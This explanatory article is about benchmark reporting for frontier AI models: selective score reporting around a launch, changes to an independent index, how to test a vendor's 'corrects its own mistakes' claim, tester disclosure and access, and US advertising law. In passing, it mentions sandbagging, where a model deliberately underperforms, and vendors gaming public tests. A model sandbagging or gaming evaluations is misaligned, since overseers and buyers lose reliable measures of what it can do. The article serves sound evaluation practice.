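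OpenAI states on its page for GPT-6 Astra that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". On ARC-AGI-3, choosing the highest score made a difference of only 1.3 points. Forlini reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published page gave the 99.9% that Astra reached at high effort. The difference can be larger on a noisier test. If five effort settings were equally good and each score varied by about 2 points between runs, reporting the highest would add about 2.3 points on average. Independent testers can also choose which effort setting to report. When Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its index, it quoted Astra's overall score at maximum effort but its leading physics score at high effort.

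OpenAI also changed several scores on the page after first publishing it. It changed Astra's rate of false answers on an internal test from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. It raised a cybersecurity score for GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%, which it said came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Some changes helped rivals, including higher scores for two Claude models on a health test.

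OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had corrected the page to show its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores shifted around a launch. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, saying that companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to improve their marketing, and that OpenAI hadn't even stated how many items its internal test contained.

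On FrontierMath's hardest tier, Claude Fable 5.1's listed score went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and a later version of the page lists 87.8% again. Astra's stayed at 97.6%. These percentages fit a set of 41 problems, of which Astra would have solved 40 and Fable 36, 32 or 34. The best case for Astra in a paired comparison is that it solved every problem Fable did. Chance alone would then produce a split this one-sided 12.5% of the time with Fable at 36 problems, 3.1% at 34 and 0.8% at 32. Whether Astra's lead is statistically clear therefore depends on how a few of Fable's answers are scored.

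### When the independent score looked wrong

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called Astra a generational leap. But *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) reported that the model scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed it joint fifth among 202 models. Users asked whether they could still trust the index. The question had practical consequences in South Korea, where the government had used the index in a competition to choose national AI models.

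OpenAI hadn't hidden the result. Its launch page listed the two models at 61.2 and 60.9.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how the tie came about. On the company's test of factual knowledge, Astra's rate of false answers fell from 92% to 51%, and its accuracy rose by 4 points. It also gained 6 points on Humanity's Last Exam. But it lost about 80 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, and 2 to 3 points each on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Astra also gained about 80 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which wasn't yet part of the index.

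Other independent results were mixed. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d’OpenAI* (2026) reports that Vals AI, another testing company, didn't find a major advance either. But Astra scored 166 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 162 for Sol and 164 for Fable 5.1. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, adds that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, with a score of 164 to Fable's 167.

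Astra had improved, but it hadn't made a leap in every kind of work. The index accurately reflected the average of its tests, but it gave little weight to the long tasks on which Astra had improved most, and some of its tests had become too easy to separate the best models. On GPQA Diamond, which was then part of the index, OpenAI's scores were 96.0% for Astra and 94.6% for Sol. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which wasn't, they were 64.6% for Astra and 22.4% for Sol. At the 15% weight that Artificial Analysis later gave Terminal-Bench-Science, the gap on this test alone would add about 6 points to Astra's lead on the index.

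### How the index changed

Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version the day after the tie, and two more followed.

| Version | Tests added or upgraded | Tests removed | Weight of private questions or answers | Astra's lead over Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | | | 20% | 0 |
| 4.2 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 40% | 4 |
| 4.3 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench | τ³-Banking (customer support) | 45% | 6 |
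| 5 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science; new versions of three others | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents) | 60% | – |

Artificial Analysis said it had been planning version 5 for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches. It said it wanted harder and more realistic tasks, less saturation, and more private material to prevent vendors from gaming the tests. It also said each change in versions 4.2 and 4.3 was justified on its own merits.

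The timing still invites suspicion because, by version 5, Artificial Analysis had removed all four tests on which it had reported that Astra did worse than Sol. Even if it had a good reason for each removal, it already knew Astra's scores on them, so Astra's growing lead isn't independent evidence that the new index is better. Readers also can't tell from the lead how much of it reflects better tests and how much reflects different priorities. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, and Astra led Sol on it by 19.2 points, which accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points in version 4.3.

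The version 5 results are also evidence against the idea that the company rebuilt the index to please OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and Astra second with 57. Six models each led at least one of the index's nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, although its overall score was only 46.

The new tests changed other comparisons as well. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 of the index and 12 points behind in version 5. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest reasoning effort grew from 10 points to 20. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. A vendor and a tester could therefore quote scores 23 points apart for the same model on the same version of the index.

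Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 in version 4.1.1 and 53 in version 4.3, although only the index had changed. A fairer check of version 5 comes from models released after its tests and the weights given to them were public, because nobody could have chosen the tests after seeing those models' results. GPT-6.2 Astra, released three weeks after version 5 was made public, scored 5 points higher than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis.

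## Reporting a result against a vendor's claim

Vendors advertise with phrases such as "corrects its own mistakes" as well as with scores. To confirm or refute such a claim, an independent tester first has to decide what result would count against it.

### Turning a sentence into a test

Suppose the vendor of Orla 2, an invented model, advertises that the model "corrects its own mistakes". This could mean anything from having fixed one error to never missing any, so a tester has to supply five details that the vendor left out.

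| Detail | For Orla 2 |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale on November 20, 2026, at high reasoning effort |
| Task | 400 new questions about bus timetables, each with one correct time |
| Conditions | No tools or hints, and the same neutral request to reconsider after every answer |
| Comparison | The model's own first answers |
| Threshold | It repairs at least half of its wrong answers and ends with more right answers than it started with |

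The threshold is a judgement, and a tester who picks it after seeing the results can get almost any verdict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, describes preregistration as best practice in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In preregistration, testers write and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start working with the model.

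Suppose Orla 2 answers 320 of the 400 questions correctly at first. When asked to reconsider, it corrects 56 of its 80 wrong answers (70%) but changes 12 right answers to wrong ones, which brings the total to 364. The 95% interval for the correction rate is 59% to 79%, entirely above half. Accuracy rises by 11 percentage points, with an interval of 7 to 15. The result supports the claim for timetable questions when the user asks for a review.

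If the interval had included 50%, the test would have been inconclusive. In that case, the tester should report the claim as not adequately tested and say how many more questions would be needed. An inconclusive result is more likely with a better model, because the repair rate is measured only on questions the model first gets wrong. A model that starts at 95% accuracy gets 20 of the 400 questions wrong. If it repairs 14 of them, its repair rate is also 70%, but the interval is 48% to 85%.

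Customers may also understand the advertisement in other ways, and each reading needs its own verdict.

| Reading of "corrects its own mistakes" | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No particular task, rate or comparison | – | Too vague to test |
| Repairs at least half of its wrong timetable answers on request, and gains overall | 70% repaired, 11 points gained | Supported |
| Does better by reviewing an answer than by using the same number of tokens on fresh attempts | 91% after review, 95% from the most common fresh answer | Contradicted |
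| Notices a false statement it made much earlier in a conversation | – | Not tested |

In the third row, suppose the fresh attempts were right on 22 questions that the review got wrong, and the review was right on 6 that the fresh attempts got wrong. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time. But the vendor never said that reviewing was better than trying again. The report should therefore print the advertisement's exact words beside each interpretation of them, so that readers don't conclude that the whole claim failed because one interpretation did.

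### What the report has to disclose

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff, and the public could comment until March 31. In early December, NIST's list of updates included no final version of the guide, but it did include a new draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

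Princeton University's comment goes through the January draft practice by practice. The draft advises testers to define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, record the settings, calculate the uncertainty, and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

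The network's guide for outside testers builds on the NIST draft. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guide in July. Under the guide, testers should keep complete logs from both the model and any LLM judge. They should also record the model version, the company serving it, the prompts, the reasoning effort, the scoring rules and the exact version of the test code. If they adjust the prompts, they should note every change and its effect.

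The two documents agree on the essentials: a stated purpose, a recorded set-up and a measure of uncertainty. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, adds that testers should disclose conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the vendor. The network's guide has no section on conflicts of interest.

Some of the network's advice is hard to follow on small benchmarks. A tester who improves the prompts should do so on one set of questions and compute the final score on another. As a starting point, the guide suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score, though it says the number of questions matters more than the percentage. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so at most about 20 would be left for the final score. A model that passed 10 of those 20 would have a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%.

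The guide also recommends comparing results with the vendor's scores early, because a hosting company may be running a degraded copy of the model. It suggests using a small exploratory set for this, which might contain only two to five questions. A model whose accuracy had fallen from 90% to 60% would still get at least four out of five questions right about a third of the time, so a tester who wants to catch this kind of fault needs a larger set.

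The guide covers existing automated tests, mainly of what models can do. It doesn't cover tests of agents or safeguards, or how to interpret results. A tester who follows it closely will have a well-documented score for Orla 2 but no rule for using that score to judge the advertisement.

Princeton's comment on NIST's draft asked for repeated runs. The network's guide partly meets this request. It recommends repeated runs but lets testers weigh the number against their budget. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to consider readers without technical training, since test results increasingly influence insurance and regulatory compliance.

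The National Fair Housing Alliance tested whether language models steer home buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. Eighteen civil-society groups then signed its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The groups asked for explicit tests of discrimination, separate results for legally protected groups, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm. An average can hide this kind of harm, because a model could give good recommendations overall and still treat otherwise identical buyers differently because of their race.

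People who checked the raw data from NFHA's own test found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. A vendor can also withdraw the model that serves as the test's LLM judge, after which nobody could repeat the test. A report should therefore name the exact judge model and state how many of its scores a person checked.

### A specimen profile

The profile below is for Orla 2. All its numbers are invented, and the intervals are 95% intervals.

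| Measure | Result | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first answer | 80% | 76–84% | 400 timetable questions, one run each |
| Consistency (pass^4) | 61% | 52–70% | 100 questions, six runs each |
| Correct answers with no false step | 88% | 82–92% | 150 traces read by experts |
| Wrong answers repaired on review | 70% | 59–79% | 80 wrong answers |
| Right answers spoiled on review | 3.8% | 2.2–6.4% | 320 right answers |
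| Recovery after a lost payment confirmation | 75% | 63–84% | 60 tasks it completed without the fault |
| Edge cases: midnight and clock changes | 66% | 56–75% | 100 questions |
| Edge cases: false premises corrected | 31% | 23–41% | 100 questions |
| Sound questions wrongly refused | 2% | 0.8–5% | 200 questions |
| Cost per question | $0.04, or $0.11 with a review | – | List prices |
| Most common failure | Keeps the old date after midnight | – | 29 of the 80 wrong answers |
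| Not tested | Photographs of timetables, languages other than English, long conversations | – | – |

Higher is better for seven of the percentages, and their average is 67%. A model that scored 67% on each would have the same average, but it would be less accurate on ordinary questions and score more than twice as high on correcting false premises. A bus company whose customers often misremember the timetable might prefer that model.

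An average can also fall when a model improves. Suppose the next version of Orla gets 360 of the 400 questions right at first, because it no longer makes the easy mistakes. The remaining 40 are harder, and it corrects only half of them. If it again changes 12 right answers to wrong ones, it finishes with 368 right, four more than before, but the average of its initial accuracy and its repair rate falls from 75% to 70%.

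An average also doesn't show how serious the failures are, so Princeton's researchers score safety separately. In their comment to NIST, they point out that aircraft systems must meet separate reliability targets for different levels of harm. A buyer can likewise set a minimum score for each important measure in a profile. The bus company might accept 80% accuracy for a planning tool that its staff check, but require a much higher recovery score before letting the model make payments.

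### A study that states its claim and hazards

In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) gave three models five difficult medical cases written by clinicians. In one, a woman pregnant with twins had pre-eclampsia and severe asthma. Clinicians marked the answers against 184 requirements, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.47, GPT 5.4 averaged 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.37.

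Ismail and colleagues followed OpenAI's guidance for outside testers and call their study a controlled comparison. They gave each model one prompt per case, with no tools or retries, and say that a different set-up might change the results. On the other hazards, they report that the cases were new, so contamination was unlikely, and that no model refused. Experts made the final decision on every mark, to guard against answers that only looked right. The study didn't test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Ismail and colleagues say five cases are too few for statistical conclusions about which model is best.

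That list omits an important hazard, which the paper discloses elsewhere. Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models' average score on it was below 0.60. This rule must have lowered the figures in their central finding, that the models met just 32% to 42% of the critical requirements. The pregnancy case also had a large effect. All three models missed 55 of the 108 critical requirements (51%), and 33 of those 55 came from that case. On the other four cases, all three missed 22 of 70 (31%).

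The harness description omits the reasoning effort, which testers should report under the network's guide. Each model also had only one marked answer per case, so the study can't show how consistent the models are.

LLM judges agreed with the experts on 93% to 95% of the marks. High agreement was easier to reach because the models failed most of the requirements. A judge that marked every requirement as unmet would have agreed 62% of the time. The clinicians also reconsidered a mark when at least two of the three judges disagreed with it, which may have raised the agreement rate if it was calculated afterward.

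The results show only that Claude scored higher than the other two models on these five cases in this set-up, not how often any of them would miss a critical point with ordinary patients.

### Access, redaction and delay

Like any customer, a tester can buy access to Orla 2 and check the timetable claim without the vendor's permission. The tester needs the vendor's cooperation to test an unreleased model or read its hidden reasoning, and the vendor can attach conditions.

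Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new terms for outside testers in autumn 2026, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
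| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto a report | Assessors publish independently |
| What the vendor can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its regulator or end the inspection. Anthropic's other testers have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has agreements with four organisations, so it depends less on one group's judgement, but the agreed scope can still rule out questions an assessor wants to investigate.

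METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence could have helped other developers speed up their own work. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the basis for METR's conclusion. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so it could still publish a finding that Anthropic might not have welcomed.

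A delay can make a report much less useful even if the vendor removes nothing from it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If a report on GPT-6 Astra had come out three months after the model's release, customers would already have been deciding whether to buy its successor.

A tester that gets much of its income or access from one vendor has a reason to stay on good terms with that vendor, even if no payment depends on the results, as OpenAI says of its outside assessors. Testers should therefore disclose who paid for the work, whether the vendor provided free use of the model, what the vendor was allowed to change, the number of redactions, and the length of any delay. If a redaction removes evidence for a verdict, they should mark the place and say whether the remaining evidence would support the same verdict.

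### The vendor's reply and secret questions

The vendor should see the results before publication, because it may notice a fault that the tester has missed, such as the use of an old version of Orla 2 or a time limit that cut off the model's answers. The tester can send the scores, the set-up and some transcripts with a deadline for comments, then publish the vendor's reply with the report. The vendor should be able to correct facts but not approve the verdict.

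The vendor has little reason to look for faults that helped its model. Suppose the key has wrong answers for ten of the 400 timetable questions, and as a result Orla 2 was incorrectly marked wrong on six and incorrectly marked right on four. Correcting all ten would raise its score by 0.5 points, but correcting only the six would raise it by 1.5 points, and those six may be the only ones the vendor reports. The tester should therefore also recheck a sample of the answers marked right, and apply every correction to all the models in the comparison.

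The vendor can't challenge questions it hasn't seen, but showing them to the vendor or publishing them may spoil the test for later models. ISED recommends holding back a large share of the questions. A small secret set isn't enough, because a developer could use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those.

ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer. If Orla's vendor disputes the answer key, a trusted body could check it against the secret questions and report how many of its answers are wrong without revealing the questions.

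A tester can also publish part of the test and compare scores on the public and secret parts. If Orla 2 does much better on the public questions, contamination is a likely cause. Small leaks are hard to detect this way. Google's exam of easy questions, for example, has 112 public prompts and 432 secret ones. Even if the prompts were unrelated and Google had split them at random, a model with about 90% accuracy would have to score roughly 6 percentage points higher on the public part before chance became an unlikely explanation.

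NIST's blind testing programme avoids part of the problem, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that participation is voluntary. A vendor that expects a poor result can therefore stay out. A report on Orla 2 could still note that the model's vendor had declined to take part, and list the claim as not tested.

### What advertising law requires

In the United States, a vendor can break the law by advertising performance that it can't back up. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content. Tossing a coin would be right about 50% of the time.

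The FTC alleged that Workado had trained its model to classify only academic writing, while telling customers that it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado advertised over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tester could check this claim directly because it specified a rate and a task.

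The case ended in a settlement, which the FTC approved 3–0. *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, dates the final order to August 28, 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. According to the FTC, the company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years.

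The order applies only to Workado and its AI detection products. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true or how much evidence a vendor needs. But the complaint relied on section 5(a) of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that also covers companies selling frontier models.

Applying it to those companies would often be harder. A claim such as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" may be too vague to disprove, and US law generally tolerates boasts that a reasonable customer wouldn't take as fact. A precise benchmark score may be true and still mislead. If Orla's vendor advertised 98% on a set of competition problems under the heading "Get your accounts right", customers might reasonably expect similar accuracy in bookkeeping. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives, so an accurate footnote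 wouldn't necessarily protect the vendor. The FTC made a similar complaint against Workado, alleging that it had sold a tool trained for one kind of text for use on every kind.

A vendor's claim that its model "corrects its own mistakes" is more specific than a boast but less precise than a measurement. A regulator would first have to establish what customers understood by it, and then what evidence would be enough to support it. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note to clients, the law firm Crowell & Moring says that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about a model's testing and training.

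Voluntary standards may make some claims easier to check. NIST's draft AI 300-1, on documenting AI, is voluntary, but it treats a company's claim that its documents conform as valid only if they meet the draft's requirements.

The date of the evidence would also matter under a standard like the one in the Workado order. If Orla's vendor had no test results when it published the advertisement in November, a favourable independent result in December wouldn't show that it had evidence at the time. If the vendor later replaced the model but kept the name Orla 2, it would need to show that the old results still applied to the new version.
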